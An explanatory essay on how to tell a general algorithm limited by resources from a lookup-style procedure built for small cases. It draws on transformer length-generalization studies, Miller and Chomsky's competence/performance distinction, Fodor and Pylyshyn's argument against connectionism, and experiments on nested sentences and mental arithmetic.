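# Competence and performance in algorithms that fail beyond a bounded range

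## What does it mean for an algorithm to work only up to a limit?

Some procedures give correct answers on small inputs and wrong answers, or none, on larger ones. The procedure may be sound but run out of memory or time, or it may never have covered the larger inputs. These two cases can look the same from outside. The difference matters in the philosophy of computation, in linguistics, where speakers seem to know rules that they cannot always follow, and in the study of neural networks, many of which are nearly perfect at the sizes in their training data but fail on slightly larger inputs.

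Three very different adders can each be right on every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 9,999. The first is a stored table of 100 million sums, with a row and a column for each number. The second is a machine that does column addition, with room for four digits of each number and five digits of the sum. The third is a person who adds mentally and is assumed never to make a mistake on numbers this short. All three give 7,424 for 4,785 + 2,639, and they agree on every other pair in the range, so we can't distinguish them by their answers within it.

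The sum of 12,345 and 67,890 is 80,235. The table has no entry for it. The machine, with room for only the last four digits of each number, adds 2,345 to 7,890 and shows 10,235. The person adds correctly until the final carry, drops it and answers 70,235.

Each case requires a different change to handle five digits. The table needs 9.9 billion new entries, and someone has to work them out by another method because the existing 100 million don't help. The machine needs room for one more digit in each number and in the sum, but the part that adds a column stays the same. The person needs pencil and paper but no further teaching.

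### The terms

A mathematical *function* pairs every input with exactly one output. Addition pairs 2 and 3 with 5, but the pairing doesn't specify how to work out the answer. An *algorithm* is a method for working it out. Logicians use the term "effective method", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) defines as a finite list of exact instructions that produces its result in finitely many steps if followed without error, and that a person could in principle carry out with only paper and pencil and no insight. The definition sets no limit on time or paper. The entry's example is the truth-table test in logic, which works in principle for any formula of the propositional calculus but is unworkable in practice for formulas with more than a few variables.

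The 100-million-entry table for adding two numbers up to 9,999 also passes this test, because it is finite and exact, and looking up an entry takes no ingenuity. So we need a narrower term. A *general algorithm* is one finite procedure whose steps apply unchanged to inputs of any size. A *lookup table* stores separate input-output pairs and has no answer for any other input.

Column addition is a general algorithm. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form, which involves aligning the two numbers vertically, adding column by column from the right, and carrying a one leftward whenever a column comes to more than 9. If a column holds the digits *a* and *b* and the incoming carry is *c* (0 or 1), the digit to write is the remainder of *a* + *b* + *c* on division by 10, and the outgoing carry is 1 if *a* + *b* + *c* is at least 10 and 0 otherwise. This rule has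 only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, which form a small lookup table that a person could well know by heart. The method is general because the same 200 cases serve every column, however many there are.

A *resource limit* is a bound on memory, time, precision or addressing (picking out one stored item among many) that stops a procedure without being one of its rules. The machine's four-digit slots are a resource limit because the rule for a column doesn't include stopping after four columns.

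*Competence* is the rule or procedure a system has, apart from the limits on using it. *Performance* is what the system does when it uses that procedure with limited memory, time and attention. The terms come from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky used "competence" for a speaker's knowledge of a language and "performance" for the actual use of that language, and he did not count memory limits, distraction or slips as part of competence. George Miller and Chomsky had already made this distinction in *Finitary Models of Language Users* (1963) with what amounts to a memory-aid test, in which a system gets more memory but no new instruction to see whether it can handle larger cases.

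"Larger" is ambiguous because it can refer to *input length*, the number of symbols or items in the input, or *number size*, how big the numbers are. Compared with the list 3, 7, 5, the list 3, 7, 5, 2, 9 is longer but has hardly bigger numbers, while 3, 900, 5 is the same length but has a much bigger number. In written addition, length and size increase together, but at very different rates. Going from four digits to eight doubles the length and multiplies the size by ten thousand. The sorting experiments in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) gave each whole number up to a fixed ceiling its own symbol and increased only the length of the list. A network of this sort can take in a longer list, but it can't take in a number above the ceiling because that number has no symbol.

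For a system that learns from examples, the *training range* is the span of input lengths or number sizes in the training data, and *length generalization* is correct output on inputs longer than any in that range. Papers differ on how much longer the inputs must be. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) uses the term for any generalization from shorter training inputs to longer inputs after training. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) uses it for accuracy on strings of every length after training on a finite sample of strings of bounded length. No experiment can confirm this stronger property, because an experiment can test only finitely many lengths. Researchers usually compromise by training on sequences up to some length and testing on much longer ones, as Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues did in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022).

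### How a transformer works

The transformer is the neural network design behind current language models. Its input is a sequence of *tokens*, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. The way numbers are split into tokens varies by model. Qwen2.5, a family of small open language models, has one token per digit. The tokenizer for OpenAI's GPT-5 splits a number from the left into groups of three digits, and any remaining digits form a shorter last group. So 12345 becomes 123 and 45, and the token 123 stands for 123 hundreds, while in 123456 the same token stands for 123 thousands.

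The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the sequence through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called *attention* combines information at each position from that position and the ones before it. For each position, the network scores each of those tokens, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and mixes the information in those proportions. A small network then processes each position separately.

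A transformer's learned numbers, called *weights*, are the same at every position, so it can run on a longer input with nothing added to it, just as column addition uses one rule for every column. However, the number of layers is fixed. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct has 28, so a 300-digit number goes through no more successive layers than a three-digit number before the model outputs the first digit of the answer.

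Attention is a weighted sum, and the order of the terms in a sum does not affect the result. Most transformers therefore have a *position encoding*, a signal that gives each token's place in the sequence (absolute) or its distance from another token (relative).

The model produces one token at a time, appending each to the sequence and running again on the result. This order is awkward for addition because the leftmost digit has to come first, while carries travel from the right. For example, 4,999 + 5,000 is 9,999, but 4,999 + 5,001 is 10,000, so the first digit can depend on the last column. *Chain of thought*, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, eases this difficulty. Each written token gives the model another run through its layers and stays in the sequence for later steps to use.

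### One failure, two readings

Bie and colleagues tested widely used language models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, on 100 addition problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Every model that did not use a computer program to do the addition became much less accurate as the numbers got longer.

Suppose a transformer adds correctly up to 12 digits and fails at 20. It may have a general algorithm but be limited by too few layers, attention too diffuse to pick out one digit among many, or a cap on the number of written steps. Or it may have a kind of lookup table with an entry for each column. A table with an entry for each sum would be too large, since there are 10²⁴ pairs of numbers with up to 12 digits and a model like Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct has about 1.5 billion weights. But a network could learn one routine for the units column, another for the tens, and so on to the twelfth. It would get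 many sums right that were absent from its training data, but it would have no routine for the thirteenth column.

Both readings predict correct answers inside the range, so correct answers there can't be used to decide between them. Delétang and colleagues illustrate the general point with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, which has infinitely many possible continuations, so choosing one requires something beyond the data. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) go further in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*. Using an argument from the philosopher Saul Kripke, they argue that success on a few larger inputs leaves the results on still larger ones just as undetermined.

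The sorting experiments show that this problem also arises in practice. Gatmiry and colleagues repeatedly trained the same two-layer transformer on lists of 16 different numbers, keeping the training data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. The trained networks sorted lists of that length perfectly. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some networks sorted as well as before, but the accuracy of the others dropped to about zero, so the networks had learned two different procedures. Only the networks that used both layers sorted longer lists almost perfectly. In one batch of 100 networks whose two layers started at the same scale, 26 came to depend on both.

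That perfect score, however, came from random lists, and 16 numbers drawn at random are seldom close together. On lists of consecutive integers, the single-layer networks failed even at short lengths. A test inside the range could therefore have distinguished the two procedures, but random sampling was very unlikely to produce one. As lists get longer and the stock of numbers stays fixed, the numbers get closer together, and the fault that was rare at length 16 becomes normal. The three adders are a harder problem because they agree on all 100 million pairs, so no choice of pair would distinguish them.

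Knowing something about a network's internal structure can help establish whether it works beyond the lengths tested. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that, for a restricted class of transformers, if a learned network agrees with its target on all strings up to some length *C*, it agrees on strings of every length. The proof represents both networks together as an automaton, a machine with finitely many states. Strings of roughly length *C* are enough to reach every state, so any disagreement would appear by that length. The guarantee requires knowing beforehand that both networks belong to the class, and checking every string up to length *C* rather than a random sample.

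### What hangs on the choice

If a general algorithm fails because it runs out of a resource it needs, its errors should reflect that shortage. The adding machine with four-digit slots gets the last four digits of every sum right, however long the numbers, so anyone who knows its width can predict each wrong answer exactly. A lookup table gives no basis for predicting the answers to inputs it doesn't cover.

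Barman and colleagues treat the way accuracy declines as a rougher sign of whether a system has the rule. They expect a system that has it to keep working past its training range, or at worst to decline gradually as memory or precision runs out. When they tested models on addition, accuracy collapsed suddenly, which they take as evidence that the models had learned something tied to the training data. This inference seems too quick. The machine has the rule, yet its accuracy drops from 100% to zero in one step on pairs of five-digit numbers, and a patchwork of special cases could lose accuracy gradually. The pattern of decline is some evidence, but only alongside an account of which resource ran out.

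The choice also determines which repair is worth trying. More memory, more paper or more written steps should help a general algorithm but not a table, which needs new entries or a different procedure. *Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026) tested two ways of getting Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to add longer numbers. After further training on 25,600 sums of up to 12 digits, the model scored 91.5% on numbers of 1 to 12 digits, 13.0% on 13 to 20 and 0.0% on 21 to 30. In the second approach, an AI coding agent wrote an addition procedure directly into new weights inside the model, without training. The agent could run the model only on numbers of up to 12 digits, but the resulting model solved every test problem, up to 30 digits. This kind of network can evidently add 30-digit numbers, which suggests that the further training failed to teach it the procedure. The comparison is imperfect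 because the agent could also run parts of its addition at higher numerical precision, so the model may have gained a resource as well as a procedure.

Success on larger inputs is the stronger test, and *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) gives the common reason, that it requires a robust grasp of the task's underlying structure. Even so, the written adders are limited by how far a carry can travel, which a count of digits doesn't measure. They can fail when five to eight neighbouring columns each have digits that sum to 9, because a carry that enters such a run has to pass through all of it. In random numbers, a run of five starts at any given column about once in 100,000 times, so a test with 100 problems per length will rarely contain one.

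Some repairs fit neither description neatly. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) compares two models on nested expressions, one that wrote its whole chain of thought as a single long text and a recursive one that handled each subproblem in a separate call. The training examples went up to 595 tokens of working in one experiment and 10 levels of nesting in another, and both models were nearly perfect within those limits. Beyond them, the single-text model's error rate rose sharply with length, while the recursive model held up until the separate pieces grew longer than those in training. Dividing the problem kept most pieces short without increasing the length of piece the model could handle. Column addition does much the same with its 200 cases. A bounded table can be a general algorithm when something calls it repeatedly in the right order.

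## How did Miller and Chomsky tell a stored rule from a device built for small cases?

George Miller, a psychologist, and Noam Chomsky, a linguist, needed the distinction to explain how people with limited memories can speak a language that is beyond any machine with a limited memory. Chomsky had concluded in 1956 that no *finite-state automaton* could generate all and only the sentences of a natural language. Hunter (2020) explains in *The Chomsky Hierarchy* that such a machine has a fixed set of states and moves from one to another with each symbol it reads or writes. Its current state is its only memory. In *Finitary Models of Language Users*, Miller and Chomsky argued that people have the full set of rules but can't always use it.

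The alternative is that people store cases. Miller and Chomsky dismissed a bare list of sentences already heard, because people understand new sentences all the time. They considered more carefully a table that gives the probability of each next word after every possible run of *k* words. With a vocabulary of *D* words, the table needs up to *D*ᵏ rows. Their example sentence, which begins "The people who called", requires a *k* of at least 15, because the verb "are" has to agree with "people" fifteen words earlier. Even with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, the table could then have 10⁴⁵ rows, and no child hears enough speech to fill it in.

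That rules out tables that have to cover every case, but not a compact device built for a limited set of cases, which is much harder to tell apart from a device with the rules.

### Two arithmetic devices

Miller and Chomsky made this comparison with arithmetic. Device F contains the rules of arithmetic but has only enough working space for some computations. A designer built device F* to do only those computations.

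Miller and Chomsky start from the fact that having a rule doesn't guarantee being able to use it. Someone who knows the rules of arithmetic perfectly can still get many sums wrong when doing them mentally, so F's failures on large sums aren't evidence that it lacks the rules. Both devices give the same answers on the sums they can both do, so their successes don't distinguish them either. But when both get more memory, F handles more cases with no further instruction, while F* can't handle even one more until someone redesigns it.

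People resemble F in this respect. Someone who can't multiply 347 by 826 mentally can usually do it with pencil and paper, without another lesson. If that person were F*, they would need a second device for the larger problems, and it would be unclear how they had acquired it or why it started to work only when they had paper. If they are F, they already know the steps, and the paper holds digits that they would otherwise forget. Miller and Chomsky described this as a transfer of learning and concluded that only devices like F are psychologically relevant.

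The inference assumes that the paper supplies only memory. It has to be blank, since a printed multiplication table would be extra instruction. The person also has to know how to use it, and schools teach the layout of written multiplication as a separate skill, so people might do better on paper because they switch procedures. Some psychologists in the 1980s thought that mental multiplication derives from the written kind. On their account, people learn to see what to write next, write it and look again, and later they imagine doing so. Success with paper would then show that a person has a general procedure for use with paper, but not what procedure they use without it. To show that people use the same procedure in both cases, we would need to find that their errors and delays in mental multiplication resemble those of the written method when it has too little space.

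Failing the memory-aid test is weaker evidence than passing it, because a system may have the rule but be unable to use the aid. For example, a sealed adding machine may contain a rule for column addition but have no way to read or write on a pad of paper.

### A grammar with a memory limit

For language, Miller and Chomsky also described how to construct the device. The device, M, stores a *generative grammar* G, a finite set of rules that produces sentences and assigns each one a structure of phrases within phrases. M takes in a string of words and tries to find the structure that G assigns to the string. Its counterpart, M*, is designed to handle the same limited set of sentences.

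A rule such as S → aSb allows the symbol S to become aSb. Together with a second rule, S → ab, it produces ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. Each use of the first rule puts one S inside another, with an *a* on its left and a *b* on its right. This is self-embedding, and its *degree* is the number of times it happens along a single path down the structure. English clauses can be embedded in the same way. "The dog barked" has degree 0, "the dog the cat bit barked" has degree 1, and "the dog the cat the rat feared bit barked" has degree 2.

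Miller and Chomsky's construction, Ψ, takes a grammar G and a number *m* and yields a *finite transducer*, a finite-state automaton that writes output as it reads. The transducer Ψ(G, *m*) can find any structure that G assigns if the structure's degree of self-embedding is at most *m*. Thus *m* measures working space, and for any given sentence some value of *m* is large enough. Context-free grammars have rules that each replace a single symbol regardless of what surrounds it. Miller and Chomsky stated the result for a restricted class of these grammars, which includes a grammar for every context-free language.

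A limit on self-embedding is enough to limit memory because a grammar has only finitely many types of phrase. If it has *V* types and the degree of self-embedding is at most *m*, no type can occur more than *m* + 1 times in a chain of phrases nested one inside another, so the chain has at most *V*(*m* + 1) phrases. In outline, the device has to store only the phrases it has begun and must return to. A list of limited length has finitely many possible contents, and each of these can be one state of an automaton. Phrases that branch in only one direction, like "John's brother's father's uncle", can go on indefinitely because they leave nothing to return to.

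No machine with a fixed memory can do better than this. Without the limit, the same construction gives a machine with a *pushdown store*, an unlimited stack in which the machine can reach only the top item. This machine can find the structure of every sentence.

At some points the transducer has a choice of moves, so one run may fail on a sentence that another run would analyse. If a run finds a structure, then G assigns that structure to the sentence, but we can't conclude anything about the sentence from a failed run.

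### Right answers without the grammar

A device can also classify every string correctly, whatever its length, without having the grammar in question. Miller and Chomsky's example has three rules: S → aS, S → Sb and S → c. They produce any number of *a*'s, then one *c*, then any number of *b*'s. An automaton with two states can recognise these strings. It stays in its first state while it reads *a*'s, moves to its second on *c*, and stays there while it reads *b*'s. It is in the same state after *c* as after *aac*, and Hunter explains that when two beginnings lead to the same state, any continuation has the same result for both. The automaton doesn't keep a count of the *a*'s, and it doesn't need one to recognise the language.

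The grammar also gives each string a structure, which shows the order in which the *a*'s and *b*'s joined the *c*. The two *a*'s and two *b*'s in aacbb can join in six orders. If both *a*'s join before both *b*'s, or the reverse, the degree of self-embedding is 1. In the other four orders it is 2. With *m* = 1, the transducer can find two of the structures and misses four, including the one in Miller and Chomsky's diagram. Longer strings have structures of ever higher degree, so no finite device can find them all, even though a two-state device recognises the whole language.

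Showing that a device has a general procedure therefore doesn't show which one it has. The two-state automaton doesn't follow G, even though it has no length limit. Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, calls two processes "weakly equivalent" when different mechanisms produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Strong equivalence also requires the intermediate steps to match. Response times can be evidence of such a match, because a theory whose steps explain how long an answer takes is better than one that only calculates the time from an equation.

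### Chomsky's statement of 1965

Two years later, Chomsky applied the distinction to linguistics as a whole. His theory concerns an ideal speaker-listener, the only kind of person whose performance would directly reflect competence. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, and the linguist has to infer the rules from it, as a child learning the language does.

This competence is more abstract than the stored rules of 1963. Chomsky insisted that a generative grammar is not a model of a speaker or a hearer. It assigns a structure to each sentence without specifying how anyone finds it, and a model of language use would contain the grammar as one component. Similarly, the equations that define addition determine each sum without specifying a procedure, such as column addition, for finding it. The memory-aid test fits the 1963 version better because it concerns a procedure that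 a system actually holds.

Chomsky also argued for keeping memory limits out of the grammar. He called a sentence *acceptable* if people find it natural and understand it at once, without analysing it on paper, and *grammatical* if the rules generate it. A sentence that begins "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out" is grammatical but barely acceptable. No single rule makes it difficult, so there is no rule to amend. Limiting how often a rule may apply wouldn't work either, because different rules applied once each can produce an equally difficult sentence.

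The trouble lies in the structure as a whole, as we would expect if many rules draw on one limited store. This suggests another way to recognise a resource limit, since it should cause failures when the total load is high, whichever rules create that load. A missing rule should instead cause failures in any sentence that needs it, even when the load is light.

Chomsky thought that people found self-embedding harder than other kinds of nesting. A shortage of memory doesn't explain this, because the best possible device with limited memory wouldn't necessarily have more difficulty with one than the other. He suggested that people may struggle to start the procedure for one kind of phrase while they are still in the middle of it. A device with this fault could have every rule and plenty of free memory and still fail. It seems partly a matter of choice whether to call this a limit on using the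 rules or a defect in the procedure.

### Memory and program in Fodor and Pylyshyn

By the 1980s, connectionist networks, which consist of simple units that pass activity to one another along connections of adjustable strength, had become a serious rival to theories of stored rules. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn used the competence argument against these networks. They argued that thought is *productive*, meaning that a person can think indefinitely many different thoughts, limits on resources aside. They held that a finite mind can do this only by building complex representations out of simpler ones, and that connectionist representations have no such parts.

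Miller and Chomsky granted that nothing proves in advance that we should set resource limits aside in this way. Limited performance could come from a limited capacity, or from an unlimited capacity with too few resources. They gave a methodological reason and an empirical one for assuming an unlimited capacity.

Miller and Chomsky's methodological reason for this assumption is that it excludes "inappropriate tricks", such as storing all the pairs that define a function. A theorist can always propose a table to explain a finite set of sums, but explaining an unlimited set requires describing a method and keeping it separate from the memory available on a given occasion. This is a weak argument about what minds contain, because a good rule for theorists doesn't prevent a brain or a network from using a table.

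A footnote gives a better version of the argument, in which the unlimited capacity follows from the theory that captures the most generalizations with the fewest independent principles. For the adding machine with slots for four digits, column addition plus an instruction to stop after the fourth column is a longer theory than column addition alone, and the extra instruction explains nothing that the lack of a fifth slot doesn't already explain.

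The empirical reason is a broader form of the memory-aid test. People often do better with more time, stronger motivation, or pencil and paper. Fodor and Pylyshyn found it natural to suppose that these change a person's memory and attention but not what the person knows.

That explanation requires a system whose memory is separate from its program. A Turing machine has a fixed table of instructions and a tape on which it reads and writes symbols, and adding tape leaves the instructions unchanged. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a finite-state automaton or a connectionist network can grow only by adding states or units. New units change which units affect which, so the result is a different machine. They concluded that networks "cannot, by their very nature, support an expandable memory", and therefore that a productive mind is not a connectionist network, although a network might be the hardware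 on which a rule-using mind runs.

David Rumelhart and James McClelland, two leading connectionists, had already rejected the premise. Fodor and Pylyshyn quote them denying that productive abilities are essential to human computation. People are bad at sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", far worse than a computer program that handles embedding by recursion (applying a rule to its own output). A mechanism that handles such sentences effortlessly would therefore explain an ability people don't have.

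Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that their theory predicts such difficulty, since performance depends on resources as well as competence. They added that recursion itself can't be the obstacle, because people easily follow "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat" and longer versions of it. To refute productivity, Rumelhart and McClelland would have to show that people can't parse any recursive structures.

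The reply is right that poor performance doesn't show a missing rule. But the dog-and-cat sentence is weak evidence for the rule, because it branches only to the right, and Miller and Chomsky showed that a device with a fixed memory can handle such sentences at any length.

McClelland and a colleague had suggested that people process these sentences phrase by phrase, using only local context. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered with questions in which a string of relative clauses separates the opening "where" from the verb it belongs to. But a device can hold one "where" in a small fixed memory, and neither example requires a memory that can grow.

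Fodor and Pylyshyn then set productivity aside as unsettled and argued from a premise that they expected connectionists to accept. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". This property is called *systematicity*. Someone who learned English from an enormous phrase book, by contrast, could know either sentence without the other. Systematicity can be tested using only small cases. Handling one case but not a closely related one suggests that a system learned them one at a time. However, a complete table would pass the test because it has no such gaps.

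### When is a finite automaton a case of F?

For any fixed *m*, Miller and Chomsky's transducer is a finite-state automaton, and it has more states when *m* is larger. Adding states seems like redesign, which would make the transducer a case of M*.

A simple grammar produces the strings ab, aabb and so on. A device can recognise them by making a mark for each *a* and removing one for each *b*. With room for two marks, it recognises ab and aabb, and as an automaton it has five states and five transitions. With room for three marks, it also recognises aaabbb, and it has seven states and eight transitions. To go from two marks to three, an engineer who had wired every state separately would have to add two states and three transitions, while one who had built a counter would add room for one more mark and leave the instructions unchanged.

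The two machines can match state for state, so we can't tell from a diagram of the states which one we have. The counter is a case of F because of its physical organisation, in which one part holds each rule once and another part holds the marks. "Redesign" has to mean changing the part that holds the rules. The memory-aid test works only if we can say which part that is, and Saul Kripke's argument casts doubt even on the test's appeal to what a machine would do with more memory.

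Pylyshyn points to another kind of evidence. If a system stores rules as individual items, it may be possible to add or delete them one at a time. Suppose both machines have room for three marks. If the counter loses its instruction to remove a mark when it reads *b*, it fails on every string. If the wired machine loses the transition that reads the first *b* after exactly two *a*'s, it fails on aabb but still recognises ab and aaabbb. Likewise, an adder that uses one table for all columns would get 7 + 5 wrong in every column after losing that entry, while an adder with a separate routine for each column could lose it only in the tens column.

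This test requires no extra memory or larger inputs, so it can be used on systems that can't be given a memory aid. It isn't conclusive, because a system might hold a few copies of a rule, each covering many cases. Miller and Chomsky described devices at the two ends of a range but did not describe systems in between.

### Can a network gain memory without a new program?

Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim is plausible for a network in which every connection has its own weight, because adding a unit requires new weights that the existing ones don't determine.

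Recurrent networks already weaken the claim. In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) asked how a system with fixed resources could handle the apparently open-ended nature of language, and trained a recurrent network on a prediction task using sentences with several embedded relative clauses. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every word, so a longer sentence requires no new ones. But everything it retains about earlier words has to fit into a fixed number of units, so more memory still requires more units and more weights, as Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued.

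A transformer doesn't have this restriction, so the 1988 argument is wrong as a claim about all neural networks. A transformer also uses the same weights at every position, but it keeps a separate list of numbers for each token, so its working memory grows with the input. Each new token adds connections to the earlier ones, but the model computes their strengths from weights it already has. Writing out a chain of thought extends this memory further, much as a Turing machine writes on fresh tape, though a transformer can't erase. The addition procedure that a coding agent wrote into Qwen2.5 solved 30-digit problems with the same weights it used for 12-digit ones.

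Extra blank tape doesn't affect a Turing machine until the machine reaches it, but extra tokens can affect a transformer immediately because attention divides a fixed total among all the available tokens. The number of layers and the length of the list of numbers representing each token are also fixed, and increasing either would require new weights.

Shared weights guarantee only that a transformer can run on a longer input. The same weights can do different things at different positions because the position encoding is part of their input. A trained model could use that encoding to select a separate routine for each column. Given a number with one more digit than it has routines for, the model could store the extra digit but couldn't add it.

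## Do human limits on nested sentences and mental arithmetic fit the distinction?

Miller and Chomsky assumed that people have rules they can't fully use. This is hard to dispute for arithmetic, because schools teach the rules and many people can follow them on paper.

Nested sentences are a harder case because schools don't teach a rule for them and hardly anyone nests clauses more than two deep. Evidence that people have a rule for greater depths therefore has to come mainly from how they fail.

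### How deeply do people nest clauses?

Karlsson (2007), in *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses*, analysed 119 real examples of clauses nested at least two deep, from seven European languages. The greatest depth in writing was three, and in speech even depth two was practically absent. Karlsson found no example of the type that linguists usually quote, "the rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt", in which the rat and the cat are each the object of the clause that describes them. Karlsson concluded that unlimited nesting is not a central feature of language in use, and proposed specific constraints on nesting.

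Trotzke, Bader and Frazier (2013), in *Third Factors and the Performance Interface in Language Design*, argue that these constraints are unnecessary. They report a search of 1.28 billion words of German that found 351 doubly nested relative clauses, about one in every 3.6 million words, and practically none that went deeper. In the 237 examples classified by type, the relative pronoun was an object in 16.5% of the outer relative clauses and 21.5% of the inner ones. If the two were independent, both pronouns would be objects in about 8 examples, and the actual number was 10. The type that Karlsson found missing is therefore about as rare as we would expect from how rare its parts are, and a grammar doesn't need a rule against it.

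The greatest depth of nesting observed is weak evidence of a limit on ability, because people also stop early when nesting takes little memory. *Multiple final embedding of clauses* reports that when clauses follow one another at the end of a sentence, each further level is about seven times rarer than the one before, down to the fourth or fifth level, although grammar sets no limit. If the 351 German examples followed the same pattern, about 50 would go one level deeper. Practically none did, so style alone does not seem to explain the difference, though the two constructions may differ in other ways. The cause could be a limit on using the rule or a limit in the rule itself.

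### A nested task with a known rule

Memory experiments can partly separate these possibilities. George Miller and Stephen Isard found in 1964 that people's recall of nested sentences dropped sharply when the sentences had more than one embedded clause. The drop might come from the grammar of such sentences or from the memory they require. Larkin and Burns (1977), in *Sentence comprehension and memory for embedded structure*, tried to isolate the effect of memory by removing the grammar.

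Students heard lists of four to ten items, at about one item per second, and had to recall them in pairs, matching the first with the last, the second with the next to last, and so on inwards. Nouns and verbs pair up in the same way in a nested sentence. One group heard digits, another letters followed by digits, and a third nouns followed by verbs. A fourth group heard real nested sentences containing the same nouns and verbs, and had to restate each as simple sentences. The table gives the average number of correct pairs. Pairing the items at random would give one correct pair on average, whatever the length of the list.

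| Material | 4 items (2 pairs) | 6 items (3 pairs) | 8 items (4 pairs) | 10 items (5 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.89 | 2.26 | 1.82 | 1.48 |
| Letters and digits | 1.80 | 2.07 | 1.68 | 1.46 |
| Nouns and verbs | 1.75 | 1.47 | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| Sentences | 1.69 | 1.25 | 1.09 | 1.04 |

The students who paired digits certainly had the rule, because the instructions stated it and showed it in a diagram. The rule applies to a list of any length, but the students still got fewer than two pairs out of five right on the longest lists. This is as close as an experiment is likely to come to Miller and Chomsky's device F, which has the rules but too little working space.

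Sentences were also about as hard as bare lists of the same nouns and verbs, and the small differences between the two groups were not statistically significant. Larkin and Burns concluded that overloaded short-term memory is enough to explain why people fail to understand nested sentences, without any special difficulty in the grammar.

They also concluded that performance declined at the same rate with all four materials. This conclusion is less secure, because scores for sentences were already near chance at eight items and could fall almost no further. Between four and six items, the number of correct pairs rose for digits and fell for sentences. The students also misinterpreted nearly 15% of sentences with a single embedded clause, which people normally follow easily, so the task was harder than ordinary listening.

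The experiment shows that limited memory could cause the failures, but not that people have an unlimited rule for sentences. A listener with the same memory but a rule for only two levels of nesting might fail in the same places.

### What kind of memory runs out?

In 1956 Miller put the span of immediate memory at about seven items. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the span is about four *chunks* when people can't rehearse or regroup the material. A chunk is a familiar group that a person treats as one item. People also remember fewer long words than short ones, roughly as many as they can say aloud in two seconds.

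A doubly nested sentence has three unfinished clauses at its deepest point, fewer than any of these estimates. Larkin and Burns found that students could nearly always recall the individual items in a short list but sometimes joined the wrong ones. The difficulty seems to be keeping track of which items belong together.

Häussler and Bader (2015), in *An interference account of the missing-VP effect*, explain this by *interference*, the tendency of similar items in memory to get in each other's way. In their example, "The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack", the verb "hired" is easy to match with its subject because the reader has just read "the clinic". At "admitted", the reader has to return to one of two interrupted clauses, one about the patient and one about the nurse, and may choose the wrong one. In the terms used here, this is a limit on addressing, because memory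 has room for both clauses but the reader can't reliably pick out the right one.

Many people have the illusion that a nested sentence is complete when its middle verb is missing, as in "The patient the nurse the clinic had hired met Jack". Edward Gibson and James Thomas found in 1999 that people rated such sentences as no more complex than complete ones, but gave significantly worse ratings when the first or last verb was missing. Gibson and Thomas suggested that an overloaded reader stops expecting the middle verb because that expectation takes the most memory. Häussler and Bader object that if memories simply faded, readers should first lose the oldest expectation, which is for the last verb.

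The same thing happens in lists without any grammar. Larkin and Burns's students recalled the outermost pairs more often and more accurately than the interior ones, and they often began with either the outermost pair or the two neighbouring items in the centre, which puts the middle pair at a disadvantage when there are three. If a general weakness of memory causes both results, it is a limit on using the rule, and a grammar without the middle verb would explain the illusion poorly.

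### Does it help to see the numbers?

Mental arithmetic also depends on a short-term store that holds information while the person works, as Hitch et al. (2024) note in *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*. In Graham Hitch's 1978 experiments, people doing sums such as 325 + 46 made more errors when more steps came between receiving a digit, or working it out, and using it. Someone who lacked the rule for the tens column would get that column wrong regardless of the delay.

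Under Miller and Chomsky's memory-aid test, people should make fewer errors if they don't have to hold the digits in memory. Repeating an irrelevant word, which occupies verbal memory, makes people worse at adding three-digit numbers that appear only briefly, but it does little harm if the numbers stay in view. People therefore pass the test, and the test is fair because the display doesn't teach them how to add.

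Even when the numbers stay in view, a second task that requires constant switching of attention interferes with carrying, and the interference grows with the number of carries. A person may therefore know the rule and see all the digits but still lose their place in the procedure. The test can fail to reveal a rule the person knows if the aid stores the digits but the person's difficulty is in controlling attention.

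### Does more time or paper help with sentences?

The evidence for sentences is less clear. Larkin and Burns cite a 1967 experiment in which teaching people the structure of nested sentences did not greatly improve their comprehension, and a 1970 paper in which rehearsal time and written memory aids helped somewhat. Together, these results would match what Miller and Chomsky predicted, since people who already have the rule need memory more than instruction.

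But the written aids were a form of instruction. In their earlier report, *Observations With Self-Embedded Sentences Using Written Aids*, Craun and Freedle (1969) used specially structured nested sentences to help readers discover the structure of more complex ones. Readers who received these aids did far better at matching subjects with verbs and objects. Many got perfect scores, while readers without the aids scored close to the minimum. This suggests that untrained readers lacked something besides memory, perhaps a rule, or perhaps only the realization that they could apply a rule they already had. Some untrained readers do seem to mistake a doubly nested sentence for a faulty sentence with one embedded clause.

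Häussler and Bader came closer to testing memory alone by giving 24 German students a printed questionnaire and unlimited time. Each student judged 30 nested sentences mixed with about 260 others. The students accepted 81% of the complete sentences and between 33% and 41% of those with the middle verb missing. Earlier German experiments had shown one word at a time and allowed two seconds for a judgement. People in those experiments accepted incomplete sentences about half the time, and about 75% of the time when the remaining verb fitted either clause.

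Readers therefore seem to make fewer errors when the words stay in view and there is no time limit, as the memory-aid test predicts, although the experiments had different participants and some used different sentences. The remaining errors don't show that a third of readers lack the rule, because a printed sentence aids memory only if the reader goes back to it, and a reader who hasn't noticed a problem has no reason to.

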